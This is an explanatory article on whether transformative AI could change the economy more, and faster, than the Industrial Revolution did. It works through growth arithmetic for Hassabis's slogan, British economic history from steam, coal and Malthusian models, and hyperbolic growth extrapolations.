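# Economic effects of transformative AI compared with the Industrial Revolution: speed, scale and resource scarcity

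## What is being claimed, and what do the numbers mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, the change from farming and hand production to machines and factories that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. AI has not yet had such an effect. In autumn 2026 Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, wrote that AI agents had improved exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". Many economists and heads of AI companies still expect, or at least take seriously, a change bigger than the Industrial Revolution within a few decades and perhaps within one. Others expect a modest speed-up in growth, or none. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the words mean. The phrase "ten times the Industrial Revolution", for example, can refer to growth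 rates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Hassabis's slogan

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the coming impact of AI would be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he gave up daily management three weeks later to become chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Most of the essay is a proposal for an American body to test the most capable AI models. Hassabis compares AI with the Industrial Revolution in one sentence and offers no calculation for the comparison.

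Hassabis had used the line before. On the podcast 20VC, he explained "10 times the speed" as a change that takes a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He also thought AI was somewhat overhyped for the coming year and badly underrated over ten years. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he multiplied the two tens to get "like a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and said this was probably an underestimate, whereas he qualified the written version with "perhaps".

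He means the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. In the essay, AGI is a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". At Stanford he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. Later in 2026, *It's Soon* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he had narrowed his estimate to two to three years.

Economists sometimes use a more demanding definition of AGI. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo takes it to mean that computing power can perform all economically valuable work. That includes plumbing and nursing, which are only partly cognitive, so a system could meet Hassabis's definition but fall well short of Restrepo's. A growth forecast based on one definition may not hold under the other.

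The term "transformative AI" leaves a similar gap between what machines can do and how much the economy changes. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, asked the contributors to a September 2025 conference to assume that it exists. Borrowing a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, they described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which they meant millions of systems at or above the level of the world's brightest minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Whether such systems would transform the economy is a separate question. The economist Ben Jones, one of the contributors, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back even unlimited intelligence.

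### The economists' statement

The day before Hassabis's essay appeared, a group of economists published a milder version of the same comparison in a four-sentence statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it on release. Within days it had close to 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right.

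Some of the signatories work for companies that sell AI. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's then chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, where he headed research on the economics of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). These ties are a reason not to treat every signatory as disinterested, though they don't make the comparison wrong.

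The statement they signed is also weaker than many of the headlines. It begins: "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." This "could" drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Both claims are hedged and the second depends on the first, so an economist who gave the whole scenario a one-in-ten chance could sign in good conscience. The ten years apply only to AI's abilities, and the statement gives no date for the economic change. The only unhedged verb is the "must" in the last sentence, which calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the matter and to steer AI so that it complements people.

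The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, went further than the joint text. In a separate comment carried by KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026), he called it "highly plausible" that AI will drastically transform economies. Cunningham, on the other hand, compared the situation to driving in fog. Axios attributed the wide agreement to the organisers' decision to keep the text short and vague.

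The public quarrel that followed was about policy, not how fast output would grow. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution ridiculed the idea that policymakers should steer a technology "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate who signed, replied that steering has to come first because the pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work.

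### GDP, growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually put numbers on "larger" and "faster" using gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year. Real GDP is GDP corrected for inflation. If a country produces only bread, and bakes a million loaves a year while the price of a loaf rises from £2.00 to £2.20, its GDP in money terms rises by 10% but its real GDP stays the same. GDP per person is real GDP divided by population, and is a rough measure of average income. When real GDP grows by 3% and population by 1%, GDP per person grows by about 2%.

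Hassabis may not have had GDP in mind. In the essay he attaches no unit to "impact", and at Stanford he was impatient with economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP. His impatience is partly justified. Agrawal and colleagues, summarising work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, note that GDP misses free digital goods and many improvements in quality. A cure for a common disease that soon cost only a few pounds would greatly improve people's lives but add little to GDP. Still, "ten times" is a quantity, and nobody can check it without a unit. GDP per person is the measure that makes a comparison with the Industrial Revolution possible.

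Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that has already grown. At 2% a year, £100 becomes £122 after ten years and £724 after a hundred. Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times, the number of years output takes to double. For a growth rate g (written as a decimal), the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer, so output that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

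World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Explosive growth means world output growing by 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years.

Because a burst of growth can end, economists distinguish a level effect, which is a one-off rise in output, from a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and a new technology raises its output by a fifth, spread evenly over ten years. Growth would be about 3.9% a year for that decade and then return to 2%, leaving the economy 20% richer than it would otherwise have been. If the technology instead raised the growth rate permanently from 2% to 3%, output after ten years would be only about 10% higher than it would have been at 2%. It would overtake output in the first case in year 19, and after a century it would be more than two and a half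 times what it would have been at 2% growth.

This matters for AI because Hassabis's slogan covers only one decade, and a decade of fast growth would look much the same in the statistics whether or not it was going to last.

### Three readings of "ten times bigger, ten times faster"

The benchmark here is a century in which GDP per person grows by 1.02% a year, roughly the British pace in the nineteenth century. That growth multiplies income by 1.0102¹⁰⁰, or about 2.76, so £10,000 a year becomes £27,600. The gain can be described as 176% of the starting income or as about 1.46 doublings, but the two measures give very different results when multiplied by ten.

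On the least demanding reading, AI would produce the same proportional income gain as the Industrial Revolution, but within a decade. This reading includes "ten times faster" but not "ten times bigger". Income would have to grow 2.76-fold in ten years, or about 10.7% a year (2.76^(1/10) − 1).

If the percentage gain is instead ten times as large, income per person rises by 1,760% rather than 176%, to 18.6 times its original level. The tenth root of 18.6 is about 1.34, so income per person has to grow by about 34% a year for ten years.

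Or suppose the number of doublings is ten times as large. Income then doubles 14.6 times in the decade, which multiplies it by about 25,500. This requires growth of 176% a year, so income grows by the same proportion each year as in the whole yardstick century.

| Reading | Income multiplies by | Growth per year | Doubling time | £10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick: a century at 1.02% | 2.76 | 1.02% | 68 years | £27,600 |
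| Same gain, in a decade | 2.76 | 10.7% | 6.8 years | £27,600 |
| Ten times the percentage gain, in a decade | 18.6 | 34% | 2.4 years | £186,000 |
| Ten times the doublings, in a decade | about 25,500 | 176% | 8 months | about £255 million |

The slogan fits all three readings. Hassabis's remark about "a hundred X" rules out the same gain in a tenth of the time, which is only ten times the pace, but it fits the other two. Ten times the percentage gain in a tenth of the time (34% annual growth) raises the average yearly gain from 1.76% of starting income to 176%. Ten times the doublings in a tenth of the time (176% annual growth) raises the number of doublings per year from 0.0146 to 1.46. Both are hundredfold increases, but the final incomes differ by a factor of nearly 1,400.

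The 34% figure is probably the most natural one, because people tend to judge the size of a boom by how much they gained. It is also just above the threshold for explosive growth. Average incomes of £255 million within ten years are hard to take seriously as a forecast. But this is guesswork about what Hassabis meant, and the results also depend on how fast income is assumed to have grown during the century of comparison. If it had grown by only 0.5% a year, the three rates would be about 5%, 22% and 65%, and ten times the percentage gain would no longer count as explosive.

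The economists' statement commits its signatories to much less, and someone who thinks explosive growth is impossible could agree with all of it. "Larger than the Industrial Revolution" requires income to multiply by more than 2.76, and "vastly shorter" could mean ten, twenty or thirty years. The required growth is just above 3.4% a year over thirty years, 5.2% over twenty, or 10.7% over ten, as calculated earlier.

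### Speed, scale and scarcity

The comparison involves three separate claims. The first, about speed, concerns the growth rate and when it rises. The second, about scale, concerns how much richer people are once the change is complete. The third is that natural resources would no longer limit humanity.

The speed of economic growth and its scale are separate measures. An economy that grew by 34% a year for two years and then returned to normal would have grown extremely fast, but the burst would add only about 80% to incomes, less than half the gain of the yardstick century. GDP per person growing at a steady 3% a year would multiply about nineteenfold in a century, ten times the percentage gain of the Industrial Revolution, without a single year of explosive growth. Evidence that AI will eventually make people very rich is therefore not evidence that it will do so in a decade.

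The claim about resources concerns what limits output rather than how much of it there is. In the essay, Hassabis wrote that humanity "could" reach a stage where resources are "no longer the limiting factor" in its progress. Elsewhere he has been more specific. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported in February that Hassabis foresaw "radical abundance" in ten to fifteen years, with new materials that would solve the energy problem through fusion or better solar power. At Stanford he spoke of using the resources of the whole solar system, which he thought would happen within ten to thirty years if the technology goes right.

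Hassabis makes two different claims about resource scarcity. A natural resource is scarce if it has a price because people want more of it than is freely available. A scarce resource doesn't necessarily limit anything important. Salt has a price, for example, but its supply doesn't hold back any country's growth. Hassabis's weaker claim is that resources could be "no longer the limiting factor". Near the end of the same essay, he drops the "could" and makes a much stronger claim when he asks what economic models a "post-scarcity world" will need.

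Fast growth does not guarantee either of them. An economy that doubles every two or three years would at first need far more copper, land and electricity than today's, and their prices might well rise. The economists' statement mentions "major gains in living standards" but not resources, so the sixteen laureates' signatures do not support the claim about scarcity.

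## How fast and how large was the Industrial Revolution, and what limit did it lift?

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the 1760s to the 1830s. Income per person grew slowly in those decades, at well under 1% a year. The faster growth that makes the period a benchmark for AI came mostly afterwards, and was still only about 1% a year. It mattered because Britain had never before grown at that pace for so long.

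### The British record

The most detailed series of British GDP per person starts in 1270. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) extended it to 1913 and fitted trend lines to separate lasting growth from the effects of bad harvests and wars. They found four different growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | 95% range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% | about 2,300 years |
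| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% | about 260 years |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% | 68 years |

The last rate is almost the same as the yardstick rate of 1.02%. Crafts and Mills picked the turning points by eye, guided by historians' accounts of the period, so 1822 means roughly "the 1820s". The ranges are also too narrow because they leave out errors in the underlying data.

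Growth picked up in the later seventeenth century, about a hundred years before James Watt's steam engine, then slowed, then picked up again. How abrupt the Industrial Revolution looks therefore depends on the earlier period it is compared with. Growth after 1822 was more than thirty times the medieval rate but only about four times the rate of the previous century.

### Where the numbers come from

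Nobody measured GDP in 1300, so Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors reconstructed it from records of output. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry 2020) explains their method. For farming, they multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield per acre, and the number of each kind of animal by its output per head. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors, then from inventories of farmers' estates, and after 1720 from farmers' account books. For industry, they used exports of woollen cloth, the capacity of every known blast furnace, the duties paid on tin and the number of book titles.

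The estimates for services are probably the weakest. Trade and shipping left good tax records, but the team assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any growth per person in those activities. To combine the sectors, they started from a table of the economy in 1841 and worked backwards, adjusting the weights about every fifty years, then divided the total by population. For the years before 1541, they estimated population from the number of tenants on a sample of manors.

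Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, built a rival series by adding up incomes instead of output. It puts English incomes during the Industrial Revolution no higher than they had been four centuries earlier. Broadberry objects that Clark assumed a constant number of working days per year, when people worked many more days by 1800 than they had after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348. If that is right (historians still argue about how many days people worked), some of the growth before 1800 came from longer working years rather than better methods. They disagree much less about the growth that followed. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark estimates that the growth of economic efficiency rose from close to zero to nearly 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800.

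Estimates of growth during the classic period of the Industrial Revolution have fallen substantially. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), put it at 0.31%, using data from Broadberry's team. The downward revision began in the 1980s with work by Crafts and Knick Harley, and much of it concerned how industries were weighted. Cotton and iron grew very fast and left good records. In an older index of industrial output, Walther Hoffmann had assigned industries without records the average growth of those with records, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% each to 12%.

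Estimates of industrial growth can depend heavily on the weight given to fast-growing industries. If cotton and iron grow by 6% a year and the rest of industry by 1%, industry as a whole grows by 1.6% when cotton and iron have a combined weight of 12%, and by 2.2% when their weight is 24%. Most of the economy was outside the fast-growing industries. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers.

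### Why steam took so long

Steam is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, which firms use across the whole economy and which prompts further inventions. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculated how much steam added to growth in output per worker in each period after the patent.

Crafts uses growth accounting, which multiplies an input's share of national income by the growth of that input per worker. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.004 × 3.9%, or about 0.02 percentage points a year, to growth in output per worker. Crafts then adds the saving from cheaper steam power. He set this at zero for 1800–1830 because a horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year in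 both 1800 and 1830. From 1830 the figures include railways.

| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam made almost no difference to growth for sixty years after Watt's patent, and its largest contribution came 80 to 100 years after the patent. Electricity took about 40 years to make its main contribution to American growth. Steam never added as much to growth as computers and telecommunications did in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when they added 0.68 percentage points a year.

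The delay had technical causes. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so for many purposes a water wheel was just as good. Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until around 1830, when each provided some 160,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines needed far less coal but also stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. By 1870 Britain had about two million steam horsepower, and nearly half of it was still in mining and cotton.

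Growth accounting does not estimate how much poorer Britain would have been without steam. It also leaves out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they were probably larger afterwards. If he is right, counting them would shift steam's estimated effect even later.

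Overall productivity followed a similar path. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. In the estimates Crafts used, TFP grew by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831 and 0.75% a year over the next four decades, despite the period's famous inventions.

### How much richer people became

British output per worker was 44% higher in 1860 than in 1800. Crafts (2016) estimates that output per head rose by more than 500%, or more than sixfold, over roughly 125 years from 1870. Combining these figures, and assuming about 10% growth in the 1860s, gives roughly a nine- or tenfold rise between 1800 and the mid-1990s. This total is approximate because the earlier figure is per worker and the later one is per head. Incomes have grown further since then.

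The worldwide rise since the early nineteenth century is of a similar size. GlobeChart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita*, which draws on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, shows average world income rising from $1,102 in 1820 to $15,200 in 2020 in constant dollars. This is a nearly fourteenfold increase, or 1.3% a year. Most of it came after 1900. The Maddison figures in HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* show world income not quite doubling between 1800 and 1900, from $1,140 to $2,180, because industrial growth had reached only some countries. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* puts average growth at 0.01% a year for the nearly three thousand years before 1750. Worldwide figures for such early dates involve a lot of guesswork, but no plausible correction would bring them close to modern rates.

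These totals affect what "ten times faster" means. Between 1770 and 1830, British output per worker rose by about 25%. The same gain in six years instead of sixty would require growth of 3.7% a year, which many developing countries have exceeded. Repeating the world's rise since 1820 in twenty years instead of two hundred would require 14% a year. So anyone comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution has to specify whether they mean the decades of invention or the two centuries of growth that followed.

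### Engels' pause

British workers' wages at first grew much more slowly than their output. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Robert Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who published an account of the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

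Allen argues that the surge in inequality was part of how industrial growth worked, rather than an accident of the Napoleonic Wars or the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846. New technology raised the demand for capital, and the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10% to over 20%. Capitalists saved and invested much of their profits. Around the middle of the century, the capital stock caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise along with output.

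Crafts disputes both the size of the pause and who gained from it. Using the newer GDP data, he found that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 44% and real earnings by 27%, which still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one.

His other point is that labour's share of national income depends on the prices of what the country produces, while what workers can afford depends on the prices of what they buy, such as food. British output included cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper very quickly. Crafts found that wages adjusted for the prices of British output rose by 40% by 1840, nearly as much as output per worker. Labour's share then hardly changes over the whole period, going from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4%. Profits did grow, from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the matching loss was in landowners' share, which fell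 from 21.8% to 8.5%.

Crafts has the better argument about income shares, because calculating them requires a series of output prices, which Allen did not have in 2009. They disagree less about living standards than the dispute suggests, since both find that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output in the early nineteenth century. That finding is still uncertain because the wage data are weak. Crafts cites two other series in which real earnings rose by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, enough to remove most or all of the pause.

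Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Mechanical spinning made yarn plentiful, which at first benefited the handloom weavers who turned it into cloth. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Another explanation for stagnant wages, given in *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), is rapid population growth. Allen also thought that wages would not have stagnated without it. Britain's population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the following half-century. Based on how wages had responded to population in earlier times, Crafts estimates that this growth should have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Wages instead rose by about 12%, so something had weakened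 the earlier link between population growth and lower wages.

### The Malthusian trap

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, described that link in 1798. He held that the power of population was "indefinitely greater than the power in the earth to produce subsistence", in a passage that the St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom* (2026) quotes. The modern version of his argument fits in two equations. The first describes output:

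Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, Z is land, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production depends on land, so 1% more land raises output by α%. Land is a fixed factor, meaning that investment cannot expand its supply.

Because the land is fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before. Farmers have to work poorer soil, or work the same soil harder. If employers pay a worker what one more worker adds to output, the wage is

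W = (1−α) × A × (Z/L)^α

Suppose α is 0.5. Doubling the number of workers then multiplies the wage by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so pay falls by 29%.

The remaining assumption is that population responds to income. When wages rise, more children are born and fewer people die young, so the population grows. When wages fall, the reverse happens.

Suppose that better ploughs raise productivity by 10%. Wages rise by 10% at first, but the population then grows, and each additional worker lowers the wage a little. With α at 0.5, the wage is back to its original level once the population is 21% larger (1.1² = 1.21). Total output is also 21% higher, so output per person is the same as before the ploughs.

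The same mechanism worked in reverse after the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of the English population, depending on the estimate, and left the survivors with more land each. Crafts and Mills estimate that this raised GDP per person by 36% but left its trend growth unchanged at 0.03% a year.

Population growth held down incomes less than the simple Malthusian model suggests. Real wages did fall between 1450 and 1600 as the population recovered, but GDP per person stayed well above its old level, partly because people were working more days. The population also responded slowly to changes in income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that after a plague the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its losses. A country could stay prosperous for centuries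 if its productivity kept rising, but England's did not before 1600.

### Coal, wood and muscle

Land limited energy as well as food. Before coal, heat came mainly from firewood and mechanical work mainly from muscle. Firewood required forest, and feeding horses and workers required pasture and cropland. Producing more energy therefore took land away from other uses.

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that coal lifted this constraint because a mine takes up very little land for the energy it yields. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce his estimates of energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules (one petajoule is roughly the heat from 34,000 tonnes of coal). Wrigley also estimated how much woodland would have been needed to supply the same heat as the coal. The last column below makes this conversion, assuming that an acre of managed woodland yields about two tonnes of dry wood a year,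 with as much heat as one tonne of coal, or about 30 gigajoules. England and Wales cover about 37 million acres.

| Year | Total energy (petajoules) | From coal | Coal's share | Woodland needed to replace the coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 7 | 11% | 0.2 million acres |
| 1700 | 169 | 84 | 50% | 2.8 million |
| 1750 | 231 | 141 | 61% | 4.7 million |
| 1800 | 517 | 409 | 79% | 14 million |
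| 1850 | 1,835 | 1,689 | 92% | 56 million |

Replacing coal with wood in 1800 would have required forest covering more than a third of England and Wales. By 1850 it would have required a forest one and a half times their combined area. The exact acreages depend on the assumed yield of wood, but the land required would still have grown if that yield were halved or doubled.

Coal supplied half of all energy in 1700, when there were almost no steam engines. People burned it for heat, in homes and in trades such as brewing and brick-making. This helps to reconcile Wrigley's account with Crafts's tiny estimates of steam's contribution to growth, because growth accounting for steam measures what engines added to output and excludes the value of a heat source that left fields free for crops.

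Clark and his fellow economic historian David Jacks still think that coal mattered much less than Wrigley claims. In their view, coal output grew mainly because demand grew, not because of breakthroughs in mining, and miners could have dug much more coal before 1760 if anyone had wanted it. Their objection is based on the idea that a resource's importance depends on the cost of doing without it, which counting acres does not measure. If coal had been scarce, people would have imported wood, used less heat, put more mills beside rivers and moved some industries abroad rather than plant 56 million acres of trees.

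That argument is good for the eighteenth century, when the land needed to replace coal with wood was still a modest part of the country and water power was still competitive with steam. It is less convincing for 1850. Small substitutions are cheap, but by then the country would have had to replace more than nine-tenths of its energy, and it is hard to see where that much wood would have come from. Still, estimating how much coal contributed to growth requires evidence on what land was worth, as well as the quantity of coal.

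### What land rents reveal

Bouscasse and colleagues use the wages of unskilled building workers in England, adjusted for the cost of living, and population estimates for each decade from 1250 to 1860. These series are among the best recorded for such a long period.

The economists derive their method from the wage equation. If productivity and land stay the same, wages and population should move in opposite directions along a fixed curve, so a shift of the whole curve is a sign that productivity has changed. They estimate the curve's slope from the Black Death, which reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level and may have distorted the data for the 1350s.

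Despite large swings in between, English wages and population were almost the same around 1630 as in 1300, which would be unlikely if productivity had been rising throughout. After about 1600, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population predicts. The paper therefore dates the start of productivity growth to around 1600, and estimates growth of 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The starting date is uncertain, but the simplest version of the model gives a 73% probability that growth began before 1680. That is shortly before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and, according to a well-known theory, made property secure enough for growth to begin.

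An increase from 2% to 5% per decade is too small to account for the Industrial Revolution by itself. The rest of the explanation appears to be that production came to depend much less on land. In the model, the ratio of total rent to total wages depends only on the exponents of the production function, which measure how important land, labour and capital are. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to nearly 20 million in 1860. If land had stayed as important, rent per acre would have had to rise more than threefold to keep up with the number of workers, even if wages had not risen. Rents rose only modestly, from which Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land's exponent, α, fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

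The fall in α changes the interpretation of the whole period. With α held constant, the model needs productivity growth of 16% per decade after 1800 to explain why wages did not collapse as the population exploded, but it needs only 5% if α falls. Some economists would call the entire difference "productivity", and the paper acknowledges that this depends on how detailed a model one wants. The detailed version is more informative because it attributes much of the acceleration to getting around a bottleneck rather than to doing everything better.

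An α of 0.54 is much higher than landowners' actual share of national income, about 22% in 1770. The two can differ if land and labour are poor substitutes, but the gap is large enough to cast some doubt on the size of the effect. The direction is more certain, since landowners' share also fell by more than half by 1860. The model does not include fuel, so it leaves open whether coal was responsible. Imported food would have held rents down too, although the Corn Laws limited grain imports until 1846. Coal is the most likely main cause, given how much Britain was burning, but rents alone cannot prove it.

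The fall in α matters because productivity growth raises wages more when production depends less on land. In the version of the model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold in an economy as dependent on land as pre-industrial England. With the dependence of 1860, the same growth would have raised them nineteenfold, even if the population had kept responding to income as Malthus described. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* considers whether AI could reduce the economy's dependence on labour as coal reduced its dependence on land.

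Land still earned rent after it stopped limiting Britain's economic growth. In 1860 landowners collected 8.5% of national income, and an acre cost more to rent than it had a century before.

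## Does the long record of growth point to another acceleration?

The world economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first eight doublings took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The eighth ended in 1975. If that pattern resumed, growth would become explosive within decades. But the next doubling took 20 years instead of the 10 or 12 that the pattern implied, and economists disagree about whether the earlier pattern was as regular as it looks.

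### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for the acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He combined the Malthusian trap with an assumption about inventions. Once someone has invented a better plough, everyone can copy it, and inventing it takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from each one.

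In symbols, technology grows at a rate of c × P, where P is population and c is each person's contribution. In the Malthusian model, better technology ends up supporting more people rather than richer people. If α again measures how heavily production depends on land, population grows 1/α times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = (c/α) × P

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate. Kremer's figures roughly fit this. In 10,000 BC about 4 million people were alive, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2% a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Kremer also compared regions isolated from one another, and found that those with more people at the start had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting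 a curve through time.

The relationship broke down soon after 1960. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, because people in richer countries have fewer children. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, shows how badly extrapolating such a curve can fail. It calculated that if world population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a day probably chosen as a joke.

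### Roodman's curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a similar equation to total output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, started from

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Y is world output, dY/dt is the amount it gains per year, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

g = a × Y^b

If b is zero, the economy grows at the same rate whatever its size, so every doubling takes equally long. If b is above zero, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b and divides the time the next doubling takes by the same factor.

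Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. The endless series adds up to 63 years, so output becomes infinite at a finite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. That date is 1/(b × g) years away, where g is the current growth rate.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But when he fitted the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the chance of output never becoming infinite was about 1 in 10^69. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063 according to his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

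That range depends on the equation being right, and other choices of data move the date. When Roodman started a million years ago instead, the median was 2041 with ten-yearly figures after 1950 and 2060 with annual ones. With data ending in 2000, replacing his output series with DeLong's moved the median from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows a wider spread. Extrapolating from about AD 0 to 500 puts infinite output between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating from the next five centuries puts it around 2100.

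Output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail by that date. Roodman rightly doesn't treat the date as a forecast. His equation leaves out the time inventions take to spread, how people adapt to changing conditions, and the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When he simulated an economy that used up its natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that economies whose growth rises with their size are unstable in either direction.

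The curve also fits badly in 2019, where the projection begins. By the formula above, world output would become infinite 28 years later only if it was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. But output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from 3.7% moves the date to the late 2060s, and starting from 3% moves it to about 2080. Roodman's equation does much worse for GDP per person, the measure used for the Industrial Revolution. The median simulated path for that series becomes infinite before 6600 BC.

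### A century and a half of steady growth

A more serious objection is that GDP per person in the United States has grown by a "shockingly steady" 2% a year for 150 years, as Halperin points out in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026). The United States has been at or near the technological frontier for most of that time, so it could not grow just by copying richer countries. Electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived during those years without lifting the trend for long. These figures are far more reliable than any for the ancient world, and they describe the kind of economy that is likely to adopt AI first. If AI matters about as much as electricity did, this record suggests growth will stay near 2%.

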